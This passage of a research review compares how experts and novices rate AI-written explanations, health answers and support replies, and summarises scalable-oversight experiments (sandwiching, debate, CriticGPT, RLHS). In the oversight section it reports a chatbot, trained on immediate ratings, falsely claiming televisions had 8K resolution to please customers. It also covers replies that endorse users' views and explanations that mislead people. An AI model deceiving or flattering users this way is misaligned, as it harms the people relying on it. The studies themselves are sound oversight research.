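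Mejía Ramos and colleagues suspect that the mathematicians found the extra detail excessive. They connect this to the expertise reversal effect, the finding that guidance which helps beginners can become useless or even disruptive for people who know more. The usual explanation involves working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once. When the steps are written out, a beginner doesn't have to work them out while also following the argument. An expert would have filled them in without effort, and now has to read them and match them to what she already knows.

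Suppose a professor and a first-year student both think a good explanation is one that helps its reader understand. The professor chooses a brief proof and the student chooses a detailed one, because each picks the proof that helps them more. They have the same standard, and both have applied it correctly.

In the choice formula, the expert and the student give helpfulness the same weight w, but the difference d is positive for one and negative for the other because a different proof helps each of them more. This is a version of the purpose explanation, because "which helps you more?" is about a different reader each time. A developer who wants explanations for beginners should ask both raters which proof would help a beginner. A developer who serves both experts and students may need two kinds of answer.

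Either of them could still get the answer wrong, because the professor may have forgotten what beginners find difficult and the student may feel that she understands a proof when she doesn't. In *Does understanding moderate aesthetic appraisals of proofs?*, Kinnear and Inglis asked undergraduates to read a famous proof about infinite sets and say how well words such as "ingenious" and "striking" described it. Students who said they understood the proof tended to rate it more highly, but the ratings were almost unrelated to students' scores on a 12-question comprehension test or to the quality of their written summaries.

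Kinnear and Inglis studied beauty, not helpfulness, but the same problem could affect ratings of explanations. A more direct method is to give each explanation to some students and test what they learned. The results could then be used to check both the professor's predictions and the students' ratings.

### Hints for beginners and advanced programmers

Mihaylova, Logacheva and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Structured LLM-Generated Feedback on Programming Assignment Performance*, looked for differences of this kind in an introductory web development course. They compared 111 novices, who had less than three years of programming experience, with 38 more advanced students. When a student submitted faulty code, the system sometimes added feedback from GPT-4o to the usual error messages. It chose at random between three kinds of feedback:

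- General feedback explained up to three problems and suggested what to do next.
- Single-issue feedback did the same for one problem only, to avoid overwhelming beginners.
- Diagnostic feedback described up to three problems without suggesting how to fix them.

Diagnostic feedback reduced the number of attempts by just under a fifth for both advanced students and novices, although the expertise reversal effect suggests it would help advanced students more. The groups differed most clearly on single-issue feedback, which reduced attempts by about 20% for advanced students but by less than 5% for novices, even though the researchers designed it for novices. The effect of each kind of feedback on the time students took didn't differ significantly between the groups.

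This is weak evidence against the effect in programming, because the study had only 38 advanced students, all taking an introductory course. It also measured how students performed, not which hints they preferred. Still, it suggests that people's assumptions about what beginners need can be wrong.

### Ratings of code explanations

Leinonen, Sarsa and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Code Explanations Created by Students and Large Language Models*, showed 954 first-year students a random selection from 54 explanations of three short functions. Other students on the course had written half of the explanations, and GPT-3 the rest. On five-point scales, students rated the AI explanations higher for ease of understanding (4.12 vs. 3.75) and accuracy (4.00 vs. 3.78). In a random pair with one of each, the AI explanation would be rated easier to understand about 60% of the time. The two kinds were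 about equally long, so length doesn't explain the difference.

The functions were simple and had descriptive names such as "CountZeros", so most students could probably check the explanations for basic accuracy. But the third function, which averages the negative numbers in a list, divides by zero if there aren't any. An experienced programmer might mark down an explanation that didn't mention this, while a beginner might not notice the omission or might find the detail distracting.

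Ratings of explanations from models newer than GPT-3 are also hard to interpret. In *Exploring the Value of Diverse LLM Explanations in Introductory Programming*, Bernstein, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 971 students sets of three GPT-4o explanations. Some sets contained three general summaries of the code. In others, one explanation covered what the code does, another the concept behind it, and a third its goal. The students rated the two kinds of set about equally helpful. Those who saw the varied explanations answered open questions correctly more often, by about 8 percentage points, but the difference wasn't statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. If the improvement is real, the students' ratings didn't reflect it.

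There is very little direct evidence on how experts and novices differ in judging code explanations. None of these programming studies asked instructors or professionals to judge the explanations the students saw. Leinonen and colleagues describe earlier research in which experts evaluated explanations from Codex, an OpenAI model for code, and a separate study in which about 50 students found explanations from GPT-3 useful. The two groups judged different explanations, so their verdicts can't be compared. Liu and colleagues' CodePrefBench doesn't provide this comparison either, because its raters were all developers and judged programs rather than explanations.

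One small study asked students and teachers to rate the same AI explanations, but the subject was art history. In *Effect of large language model assistance on undergraduate art history question-answering performance*, nine fine arts students and three university teachers rated explanations that DeepSeek-V3 had written for ten difficult questions. The students' average scores for different qualities ranged from 4.46 to 4.61 out of 5, and the teachers' from 3.97 to 4.23. The teachers may have noticed more faults, expected more, or been stricter markers. The averages also don't show whether the two groups preferred different explanations, because a strict teacher and a generous student can rank all ten in the same order.

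## Ratings of the same health answers by patients and by clinicians

Teachers and students usually agree that an explanation should help someone understand, but doctors and patients may agree less about what a health answer should do. The patient wants to know what is wrong with her and what to do about it, preferably in a kind tone. The doctor may be thinking about everyone who could read the answer, including the rare patient whose symptoms mean something worse.

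This makes health advice the best case for the purpose explanation and suggests a way to test it. If patients and clinicians differ because they are answering different questions, they should agree more when researchers ask them the same question.

### When each group gets its own questions

Many studies can't provide this test. In *Physician vs. AI-generated messages in urology*, Robinson, Qiu and colleagues (2024) collected 20 common patient questions about an enlarged prostate. Four urologists and two chatbots based on GPT-4 answered each one. Five men aged 56 to 82 with no medical background, three of whom had been treated for the condition, ranked the six answers to each question by how much they would like to receive them. Two specialist urologists scored the same answers for accuracy and completeness, using a key that three urologists had prepared. Tone was the only quality that both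 groups assessed.

| Question | Who judged | Chatbots' answers | Urologists' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference, from 1 (best) to 6 | Volunteers | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Empathetic tone, out of 5 | Volunteers | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| Empathetic tone, out of 5 | Specialists | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Accuracy, out of 6 | Specialists | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| Completeness, out of 3 | Specialists | 2.4 | 1.6 |

The average ranks imply that a volunteer put a chatbot's answer ahead of a urologist's a little over 70% of the time. The specialists did not say which answers they preferred, but they found the chatbots' answers more complete and about as accurate, so they might well have preferred them too. Both groups rated the chatbots' tone higher than the urologists', by almost the same margin.

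The specialists and volunteers came closest to disagreeing on the answers about the operation itself. The specialists rated the urologists' answers 4.8 for accuracy on average and the chatbots' 4.2, but the volunteers still preferred the chatbots' answers. The difference in accuracy could be due to chance, and the specialists' scores are unreliable for individual answers because the specialists agreed little with one another (kappa was 0.18 for accuracy and 0.04 for tone).

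In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), physicians and lay people rated the same answers on entirely different criteria. ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro each answered 30 questions from AskDocs, a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. Five physicians rated the answers for logic, accuracy, completeness, urgency and potential harm. Ten lay people rated them for trustworthiness, ease of understanding and whether they could act on them. The physicians' scores differed clearly between the models, with ChatGPT ahead on most measures, while the lay people rated all three about equally well.

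The lay people did not necessarily miss what the physicians noticed, because three answers can be equally easy to read and still differ in accuracy. Physicians might also have found them equally easy to read. The researchers capped Claude's answers at 300 tokens, or a little over 200 words, which could have lowered its completeness score without making the answers harder to follow.

Lay people tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated them as more accurate and complete. They may have been right about which answers were harder, since a complete answer usually contains more conditions and exceptions. Finding these answers harder doesn't mean that they preferred inaccurate ones. For Gemini's answers, lay people's trust rose with physicians' accuracy ratings.

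Shekar and colleagues' study has a similar mismatch, since physicians judged whether the AI's advice was accurate and lay people judged whether they trusted it. Asking both groups both questions would fix this, because any difference in their accuracy scores would then be a disagreement about accuracy. When patients score an answer high for ease and physicians score it low for accuracy, the two groups may not disagree.

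### When both groups get the same questions

In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025) asked 150 members of the public and 23 licensed therapists to rate the same kinds of answers using the same five statements. The questions came from Counsel Chat, a site where therapists reply in public. Each question had one answer from a therapist and one from ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama. Participants said how much they agreed that an answer was clear, supportive and respectful, that it addressed the question, and that they liked it overall.

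Both groups rated the AI answers higher on all five statements. The therapists also rated them higher on a sixth statement, shown only to them, that the answer was acceptable from a professional perspective. If professional duty made therapists judge differently from the public, the difference should have appeared in their ratings of this sixth statement.

Yet about three-quarters of the public said they would rather get help from a human therapist, and 70% of the therapists were extremely unlikely to recommend a language model for the kind of advice given in a therapy session. People can prefer a piece of writing without wanting to rely on its source, and preference data record only the preference.

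The therapists' ratings are less certain than the public's because only 23 therapists took part. The therapists' answers also came from a public message board, where therapists don't do their most careful work.

Young people and professionals gave more mixed verdicts in *ChatGPT as a mental health advisory service* (Skjuve, Følstad and Brandtzaeg, 2026). The researchers took 36 questions from a Norwegian government advice service for teenagers and paired the service's own answers with answers from GPT-4. Without knowing the source, 123 people aged 16 to 20 and 31 professionals who work for the service rated whether each answer acknowledged the person's feelings, addressed the question, was clear, and gave useful guidance.

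The young people rated ChatGPT significantly higher for relevance and usefulness, and 52% of them recommended its answers, while 19% recommended the professionals' answers. The rest had no consistent preference. Among the professionals, 42% recommended ChatGPT's answers and 35% recommended their colleagues', a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Skjuve and colleagues compared the two groups directly and found no statistically significant difference on any of the four criteria or in the recommendations. With only 31 professionals, the ten-point gap in support for ChatGPT has a margin of error of about 20 points either way. A clear preference in one group and an unclear one in the other don't establish a difference between the groups.

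The two groups gave somewhat different reasons. Young people most often praised ChatGPT for concrete advice. Professionals mentioned warmth more often, and 29% of them praised the compassionate tone of their colleagues' answers, compared with 11% of the young people. Five of the 31 professionals found ChatGPT too detailed or difficult to process, but only 1% of the young people did. One professional objected that diagnostic manuals were irrelevant to teenagers.

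Here the professionals were partly predicting what a teenager could cope with, and teenagers are in a good position to check that prediction. But these teenagers were reading other people's questions in a classroom, and someone in distress might manage less text.

Norwegian rules also generally prevent professionals from giving individual healthcare recommendations online. Some young people may have preferred ChatGPT because it gave them specific advice that the professionals were not allowed to give.

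Skjuve and colleagues also describe a 2024 study of questions about sleep in which the groups did disagree. Lay people found ChatGPT's answers more empathetic and more helpful than those of sleep specialists. Professionals agreed about the empathy but found the specialists' answers more helpful. The purpose explanation would predict this pattern, because a reader's own purpose can affect her judgment of helpfulness more than her judgment of empathy.

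The agreement in the two mental-health studies may not extend to dangerous advice. Wang and colleagues checked all the answers for harmful content before showing them to anyone, and Skjuve and colleagues left out questions about suicidal thoughts, eating disorders and sexual abuse. These sensible precautions removed the cases in which a clinician would worry most about safety.

### Who can tell whether a reply is empathetic

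In *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, Richter, Buszello and colleagues (2026) reviewed ten studies and found that AI replies scored higher for empathy than physicians' replies in five of six direct comparisons. Results for patient satisfaction were mixed.

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) tested whether experts and lay people recognise the same empathy. It used 200 text conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. Crowd workers, several language models and three communication experts answered 21 questions, such as how far the supporter validated the other person's emotions. The questions came from four rating schemes.

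| Raters compared | Median weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| Pairs of experts | 0.58 |
| Experts and a language model | 0.60 |
| Experts and crowd workers | 0.33 |

Even when both groups answered the same questions, the crowd workers still gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21. In one conversation, the supporter replied, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treats a personal trouble as something everyone has. One crowd worker agreed, but the others thought the reply validated the person's emotions, showed understanding or encouraged them to say more.

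Kumar and colleagues suggest that crowd workers credit supporters for meaning well, while experts judge their wording. If so, the crowd workers may have noticed the clumsy wording and forgiven it, which would be a difference in standards. They may also have put in less effort. The language model's close match with the experts suggests that much of the experts' standard can be written down as instructions that lay people may never have learned.

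In one of the four datasets, the researchers could also compare both groups with the people who had asked for support. These people had rated how understood, accepted and cared for they felt, and the other raters estimated the same things. The support-seekers' own ratings are the closest thing to correct answers about how a reply made them feel. Novice crowd workers matched those ratings better than experts did on six of the nine questions, with a median kappa of 0.33 compared with 0.11.

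This result may exaggerate the experts' mistakes. Weighted kappa falls when one rater is consistently stricter, even if both raters put the replies in the same order. An expert who ordered the replies exactly as the support-seekers did, but scored each one two standard deviations lower, would get a weighted kappa of about 0.33. Kumar and colleagues also warn that support-seekers and crowd workers may both have given generous scores out of politeness. Correlations would help show whether the experts misjudged which replies helped or just scored more harshly.

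### Soothe, Reframe and Endorse

A reply that makes someone feel better can still do her a disservice by confirming a mistaken view of what happened. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, studied this problem with replies that GPT-5.6 wrote to people venting or asking for advice on Reddit. They divided emotional support into three behaviours:

- **Soothe** means comforting the person by acknowledging her feelings, calming her or affirming her worth.
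- **Reframe** means offering another way to see the situation. This includes suggesting a different explanation, describing a general psychological pattern or gently questioning whom she blames.
- **Endorse** means agreeing with her account of other people's motives or her moral judgement of them, or raising the emotional temperature. "They clearly don't respect you" is an example.

Raters marked whether each of nine detailed behaviours, three under each heading, was present and how strong it was. Two clinically trained raters scored 60 replies. Ninety-four American adults used a simplified version of the scheme, and about three rated each reply.

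| Agreement between | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two experts | .80 | .69 | .40 |
| Individual lay raters | .27 | .26 | .08 |
| The lay average and the expert average | .53 | .51 | .41 |
| Rough ceiling if only noise separated the groups | .68 | .65 | .34 |

The figures in the first three rows are from Chi and colleagues, who used an intraclass correlation for the lay raters and weighted kappa for the other comparisons. The two statistics are similar enough for a rough calculation.

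By the Spearman-Brown formula, averaging three lay raters should raise their reliability for Soothe from .27 to about .53, and averaging the two experts should raise theirs from .80 to .89. Both averages still contain noise, so they can't match perfectly, even if the two groups would agree given unlimited raters. The highest agreement to expect is roughly the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, which is .68 for Soothe.

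The actual agreement on Soothe was .53, and the result for Reframe was similar. Noise therefore explains much of the poor match between individual lay raters and experts, but probably not all of it. Lay people and experts also seem to differ somewhat about what counts as comforting someone or offering a new perspective.

For Endorse, the groups agreed slightly more than the ceiling allows, which shows how uncertain the ceiling is. The margin of error for agreement between lay raters runs from just below zero to .19. Lay people disagreed with one another so much about Endorse that three ratings per reply are too few to show whether they share a view that differs from the experts'.

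Chi and colleagues also counted the behaviours that lay raters missed. In 30 cases, both experts marked one of the Endorse behaviours as present, but the lay majority marked it in only 18 (60%). The lay raters left the behaviour unmarked in 86% of the cases where both experts considered it absent, so they weren't marking at random.

A bigger panel would fix this only if the misses were random. If all lay readers catch the same 60% of cases and miss the other 40%, a panel of any size will still catch 60%.

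When a lay reader doesn't mark a flaw that an expert marks, the lay reader may have seen it and disagreed that it was a flaw. Suppose a woman writes that her sister has skipped her last three birthdays, and the reply says the sister doesn't respect her. An expert marks this as an unproven claim about someone's motives. A lay reader may have noticed the claim and thought it was obviously true.

### Whether people mind being agreed with

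Chi and colleagues had the model answer each post without special instructions, as a close friend, and as a therapist. Across all replies, those written as a friend endorsed the user's account more and reframed it less than those written as a therapist. Lay raters found the two about equally helpful, rating them 2.87 and 2.78 out of 4. The researchers conclude that preference-based evaluations fail to detect endorsement.

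The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the study compared average ratings of the friend and the therapist, not of replies with and without endorsement. The share of replies that stated uncertain motives or outcomes as fact was 13 percentage points higher for the friend than for the therapist. Even if lay raters took a full point off every such reply, the friend's average would fall by only 0.13 relative to the therapist's, and higher ratings for its friendliness might offset that. The study also doesn't report whether the experts found the therapist's replies more helpful.

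Chi and colleagues accept that endorsement may benefit someone who has been treated unfairly, and they did not measure whether it harmed anyone. The lay raters were also reading about other people's troubles. They might have been more pleased by agreement, or more wary of it, if the troubles had been their own.

### Comfort and safety

There is a good argument for taking patients' ratings at face value. A patient knows better than a doctor whether she understood an answer or felt brushed off, so a developer has reason not to let the doctor overrule her on these points. Her understanding matters because accurate advice is of little use if she can't follow it.

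But a patient who chooses the more comforting answer hasn't agreed to give up safety. The men who ranked urology messages presumably assumed that all six answers were medically sound. A man who learned that his favourite contained a dangerous mistake would probably have changed his ranking. Asking patients which answer they would rather receive doesn't prompt them to look for such mistakes, and many couldn't find them if they tried. A patient's purpose and skill can therefore both contribute to the same choice.

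Patients and doctors could also disagree about safety when both know the risks and want the patient to be safe, because they weigh a missed emergency against an unnecessary hospital visit differently. A doctor may want everyone with a certain kind of chest pain to go to hospital, because she would have to answer for any heart attack she missed. A patient who has had the same pain ten times without harm may accept a small risk to avoid another night in a waiting room.

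If a developer averages the two groups' ratings, the result can hide a difference in safety. Suppose one answer scores 5 out of 5 for comfort and 2 for safety, and another scores 3 and 4. Both average 3.5, so a reward model trained on the average would treat them as equally good, and a little more warmth would put the riskier answer ahead. Instead, clinicians could rule out answers below a minimum level of safety, and patients could choose among the rest. Clinicians would have to rate safety separately, because their overall preference may also reflect their taste in style.

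The developer still has to decide how safe an answer must be. Clinicians can estimate how often an answer would lead to harm, but the patients who would bear that harm should have a say in how much risk to accept for advice they can use.

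## Experiments that inform, assist or train raters

If novices lack only skill, they should agree with experts once somebody shows them what they missed. AI safety researchers have run several experiments that come close to testing this, as part of their work on a problem they call scalable oversight. They expect AI systems to produce work that people can't check unaided, and they want to know whether people could check it with help from other AI systems.

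Most of these experiments measure which answer people think is correct, not which one they prefer, so they would not identify a person who noticed a mistake and preferred the answer anyway.

### Non-experts with an unreliable assistant

In 2021, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed studying the problem on tasks that a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get expert-level work out of the model, and the experts only check the result at the end. She called this "sandwiching" because the model's ability is between the two groups'.

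In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version with a chatbot. One group answered 100 multiple-choice exam questions, many on specialised subjects. Another answered 100 questions about stories of about 5,000 words, with only five minutes per question. Participants could ask the chatbot anything, but it often made mistakes. They also answered a separate set of questions without it.

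| Who answered | Exam questions | Questions about stories |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Chatbot alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Participants with the chatbot | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The chatbot closed a little over half of the gap between participants and experts on the exam questions, and slightly more on the stories. The participants also did better than the chatbot alone, so they weren't just copying its answers. Some participants asked about each option separately, restarting the conversation in between, to see whether the chatbot contradicted itself. Others asked for quotations they could look up in the story.

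The participants' average confidence on the exam questions rose from 54% to 80%, which was more than their accuracy justified. They sometimes accepted plausible but false claims because they didn't know enough to check them. When a confidence-weighted vote gave an exam answer the maximum certainty of 99%, the answer was right only 81% of the time.

These results come from only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues removed a fifth person from each group because their unaided scores, 84% and 89%, were too high for a non-expert. The story task mostly measured the effect of limited time, since the "experts" in the last row were people who could read the whole story.

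### Two advisers who disagree

A single assistant can mislead people when it is wrong. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an opponent would expose the assistant's mistakes. Human judges chose between two answers to a question about a story they couldn't see. In a debate, two copies of a model that had read the story argued for opposite answers over three rounds. In a "consultancy", one copy argued for a single answer, and the researchers assigned it the wrong one half the time.

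Judges who could not read the stories were right 60% of the time without help, 78% with one adviser and 88% after a debate. People who can read the stories get at least 89% right.

The researchers then made the advisers more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the most convincing one. They tested these advisers with language models as judges. Greater persuasiveness made the judges less accurate when they heard a single adviser, but more accurate when they heard two debaters, because it helped the debater with the correct answer more than its opponent.

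The correct debater probably had this advantage because it could quote the story. A program marked every quotation that matched the text, and the researchers told judges to trust only those. Khan and colleagues expect that without this check, a debater could invent a story in which its answer was right.

The judges also lacked only information, whereas novice raters may lack skill or apply different standards. Someone who can't follow a proof may still not know whether it is correct after hearing two mathematicians argue about it. And two critics arguing over whether a passage is too ornate can both quote it accurately without settling the disagreement.

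### Pointing out errors to raters

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI studied a setting closer to ordinary preference data collection. They trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to comment on faults in other models' answers. To know where the errors were, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written.

CriticGPT caught many more of these bugs than other contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. The researchers thought the contractors caught fewer mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and less because the bugs were hard or involved an unfamiliar library. So attention may have mattered more than knowledge, even among experienced programmers.

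The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a rater had called "flawless". Most of these tasks did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, another rater looked at the answer and the criticism together, and in 24% of these cases found a problem serious enough to lower the score substantially. When a second rater saw "flawless" answers without criticism, they gave a similarly low score only 6% of the time.

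This suggests that many of the original raters had missed something they would have cared about. However, the comparison is biased in CriticGPT's favor, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had already found a problem. CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist, so some raters may have marked down a sound answer. But when contractors wrote reviews with CriticGPT's comments already filled in, they often deleted some of them.

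Raters comparing criticisms of the same code agreed with one another more when they could see a description of the known bug. Some of their earlier disagreement must have come from not knowing what was wrong with the code.

### Showing raters the consequences

A rater can also find out about a flaw by living with the result. In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot advises customers who are choosing between three products. It can see every product's features, while the customer has to ask. The customer's true benefit depends on what she buys:

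- Buying nothing scores 0.
- Buying a product that lacks the feature she needs scores −1.
- Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price she paid. If she pays $400 when a $300 product would have done, she scores 0.75.

When customers rated the chatbot straight after the conversation, training it on their ratings made them more satisfied but worse off. Their average benefit eventually fell below zero, so on average they would have done better to buy nothing. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. Liang and colleagues then had customers rate the chatbot after they learned how their purchase had turned out. Training on these later ratings raised both satisfaction and benefit, and the chatbot correctly said that no television on offer had 8K.

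The customer wanted the same television before and after the purchase, so only her knowledge had changed. But another language model simulated the customers who supplied the training data, and the researchers had given them fixed requirements. The experiment shows what would happen if the skill explanation were true, but not how often it is true of people. Liang and colleagues also tested the trained chatbots on human participants, who made better purchases and were more satisfied when they used the version trained on later ratings.

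The method works only when later information could change a rater's judgment. A patient might discover that comforting advice delayed her treatment, but a reader who enjoyed a sentimental story may never have reason to regret it.

### Explanations that mislead

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, measured how often people changed their minds for bad reasons. In the study, 623 people without medical training judged whether each of 12 skin photographs showed a melanoma (a dangerous cancer) or an ordinary mole. An AI also gave a verdict on each photograph, and the researchers arranged for it to be right ten times and wrong twice.

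Some participants saw only the AI's verdict and its confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the verdict, a set of similar photographs, or an explanation GPT-4V had written. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy rose or fell.

| What participants saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Verdict and heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
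| Verdict and similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Verdict and written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The written explanations had the largest effect in both directions. In one case, the AI mistook an irregular mole for melanoma, and the explanation pointed out that the mole's two halves didn't match. That sounds like evidence to someone who doesn't know that harmless moles can be irregular too. Still, the AI's verdict alone accounts for about two-thirds of each change, so participants were mostly following the verdict, and the explanation made them follow it more.

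The participants may have been less gullible than they seem from the figures. They were right about 70% of the time on their own, so their accuracy had more room to fall than to rise. If that rate applied to every photograph, correct advice with an explanation fixed about 45% of their mistakes (13.4 out of 30), while wrong advice led them to change about 30% of their correct answers to wrong ones (21.1 out of 70). This calculation is rough because the photographs the AI got wrong were probably harder for people too. On average, the explanations raised accuracy by 7.7 points. If the effects stayed the same size, an AI that was right less than about 61% of the time would lower their accuracy overall.

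The researchers gave 153 primary care physicians a different task, naming the disease in a photograph without a list of options. AI advice raised their accuracy from 11.5% to about 33%. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, lead author Orson Xu suggested that experts check an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced people treat it as part of the evidence.

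That may be true, but the physicians' accuracy had little room to fall. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would score the same as one who ignored the AI. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the two tasks are not directly comparable, so they also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. They counted people as deferential if they were right only when the AI was right, and the share of deferential people was about seven percentage points higher among the students. But this definition would also include a student who ignored the AI and couldn't diagnose the difficult photographs.

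Physicians were also more deferential when they saw the AI's verdict before making their own. With written explanations, the share of deferential physicians was 19 percentage points higher than when they made their own verdict first.

Other research suggests that expertise gives only partial protection. In *Deciphering Diagnoses*, Umerenkov, Zubkova and Nesterov (2023) found that explanations from a language model made three experienced doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis, although 5% to 30% of the model's outputs contained potential errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, even when the AI showed what had influenced it. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports both effects in its title.

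Studies of dermatologists have produced conflicting results on whether AI explanations help. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), explanations made clinicians agree with the AI more but did not significantly improve their accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), explanations improved accuracy, from 84.0% to 86.3% in one part of the experiment. Experienced dermatologists benefited no more than the others.

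### How to tell correction from persuasion

A novice who switches to the experts' choice after reading a criticism may have trusted a confident critic without recognizing the flaw. Researchers can measure how often this happens by telling some raters about an invented flaw and counting how many switch.

Khan and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both included wrong advice for this reason. Suppose that a criticism of a real flaw raises novices' support for the better answer from 35% to 70%, and an equally confident criticism of an invented flaw shifts their support by 20 points. Then perhaps 15 of the 35 points came from checking the criticism and the other 20 from trusting it.

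However, a novice who believes in an invented flaw still reveals something about her standard. If she rejects a health answer because someone falsely told her that the dose was wrong, she is mistaken about the dose but evidently cares whether it is correct. A novice who says she sees no error but switches her preference anyway is probably being polite.

Several other comparisons help:

- Some raters should see only the critic's verdict, without reasons. In the Columbia study, this showed how much of the change came from the verdict alone.
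- Some should judge the answer again without any criticism, because people change their minds anyway. The 6% in McAleese and colleagues' experiment is a baseline of this kind.
- Raters should record their own choice before they see any advice, so that researchers know who changed her mind.
- Raters should later judge new outputs without help. A person who has learned to find a kind of error will find it again, while a person who deferred to the critic will have nobody to defer to.

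Showing raters evidence is also better than telling them a conclusion. For example, a novice programmer who watches a program crash doesn't have to trust anyone's opinion of the code.

Answering the question requires an experiment that records novices' preferences, shows them the flaws experts noticed mixed with some invented ones, and then asks for their preferences again. None of these experiments did exactly that. McAleese and colleagues came closest, but their raters were not all novices and the study had no invented flaws of this kind. The experiment would be even harder to run on fiction, because a researcher can more easily make a false claim that a dose is wrong than that a phrase is a cliché.

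### Raters who check their scores again

Developers often try to improve judgements by instructing raters more carefully or having them reconsider. One example is *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), which collected ratings of 1,600 computer-written news summaries. Five crowd workers and three experts who had written papers on summarisation scored each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. Both groups had the same instructions.

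In the first round, the experts agreed with one another slightly less than the crowd workers did (an agreement statistic of 0.41 versus 0.49). In a second round, experts had to recheck any score that was more than two points away from a colleague's if the other two experts were within a point of each other. Agreement among the experts rose to 0.71.

The second round probably corrected some slips, but the experts could see one another's scores while they reconsidered, so an expert with an unusual opinion may have given way because she was outnumbered. Fabbri and colleagues recognised this risk and encouraged the experts to remain critical. Having the experts score the summaries again without seeing the others' scores would have been a better test. *One Prompt To Rule Them All* (2024) describes a stronger push towards agreement, in which three raters discussed their scores until none differed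 by more than one point.

The crowd workers had no second round, so SummEval doesn't show whether novices come to agree with experts after more instruction. The crowd workers' average scores had almost no correlation with the experts'. Researchers usually rely on the experts' scores. In *HaRiM+*, for example, Son, Park and colleagues (2022) followed other work in using only the expert scores to test an automatic measure of summary quality.

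One summary shows how experts and crowd workers could give different scores without having different tastes. It contained no factual errors but ended a sentence with "camera camera camera". The experts gave it 5.0 for consistency and 1.7 for fluency, while the crowd workers gave it 3.2 and 2.8. The crowd workers seem to have noticed that something was wrong and mistakenly lowered the consistency score for it. Explaining what "consistency" means in this task might have brought their scores closer to the experts' without changing what they notice or like.

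Feedback alone doesn't always teach people much. Bowman and colleagues' participants learned the correct answer after every question, yet their accuracy with the chatbot rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the task. The questions covered so many subjects that learning one answer rarely helped with the next question.

### Changes in artistic taste

Courses in literature or art give students new information, but they also familiarize them with particular works, and familiarity can change taste even without explanation. The psychologist James Cutting reported in 2003 that he had repeatedly shown his students lesser-known Impressionist paintings during lectures on another subject, for a few seconds each and without comment. When choosing between paired paintings, other students tended to prefer the more famous one, but by the end of the course his students no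 longer did.

Cutting's students had learned nothing about how to judge a painting. If a similar change followed an art history course, a researcher could easily mistake the effect of familiarity for better judgement.

But familiarity doesn't make people like everything more. In *Mere Exposure to Bad Art* (2013), Aaron Meskin, Mark Phelan, Margaret Moore and Matthew Kieran repeated the experiment with Thomas Kinkade, an American painter of glowing cottages whom critics generally despise. Students liked his paintings less if they had seen them more often. Their liking for paintings by the Victorian artist John Everett Millais did not fall in the same way. One explanation is that repeated viewing gave students time to notice the flaws in Kinkade's work, as Hume would have expected. But the study used only one painter of each kind, so the difference could be due to something other than quality,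 such as Kinkade's bright colours becoming tiresome.

A study of a writing course would therefore need a comparison group that reads the same books without any teaching.

### Mill's competent judges

Suppose a reader takes a poetry course and comes to prefer Whitman to ChatGPT's imitation of him. Although she changed her mind honestly and nobody deceived her, it isn't clear whether her new preference corrects the old one or just replaces it.

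In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill proposed finding out which of two pleasures is better by asking people who know both. If all or almost all of them clearly prefer one, and not because they feel morally obliged to, it is the more desirable. If they disagree, the majority decides. Mill thought people who prefer the lower pleasure usually know only that one.

This seems to favour trained readers, because they know both easy and difficult poems, while most general readers know only the easy ones. But Mill required judges to be capable of enjoying both, not just familiar with both. A poet who has spent years learning to avoid regular rhymes may no longer be able to enjoy them, in which case she doesn't meet Mill's requirement either.

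Mill noticed that some people who know the higher pleasures later give them up. He replied that the capacity for them is like a delicate plant that dies without nourishment, so these people have lost the ability to choose. But his critics can argue that a change of taste towards difficult pleasures can also be a loss of capacity. Mill's test therefore needs some way of telling which changes are losses that doesn't rely on the judges' preferences.

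### Aspiration and transformation

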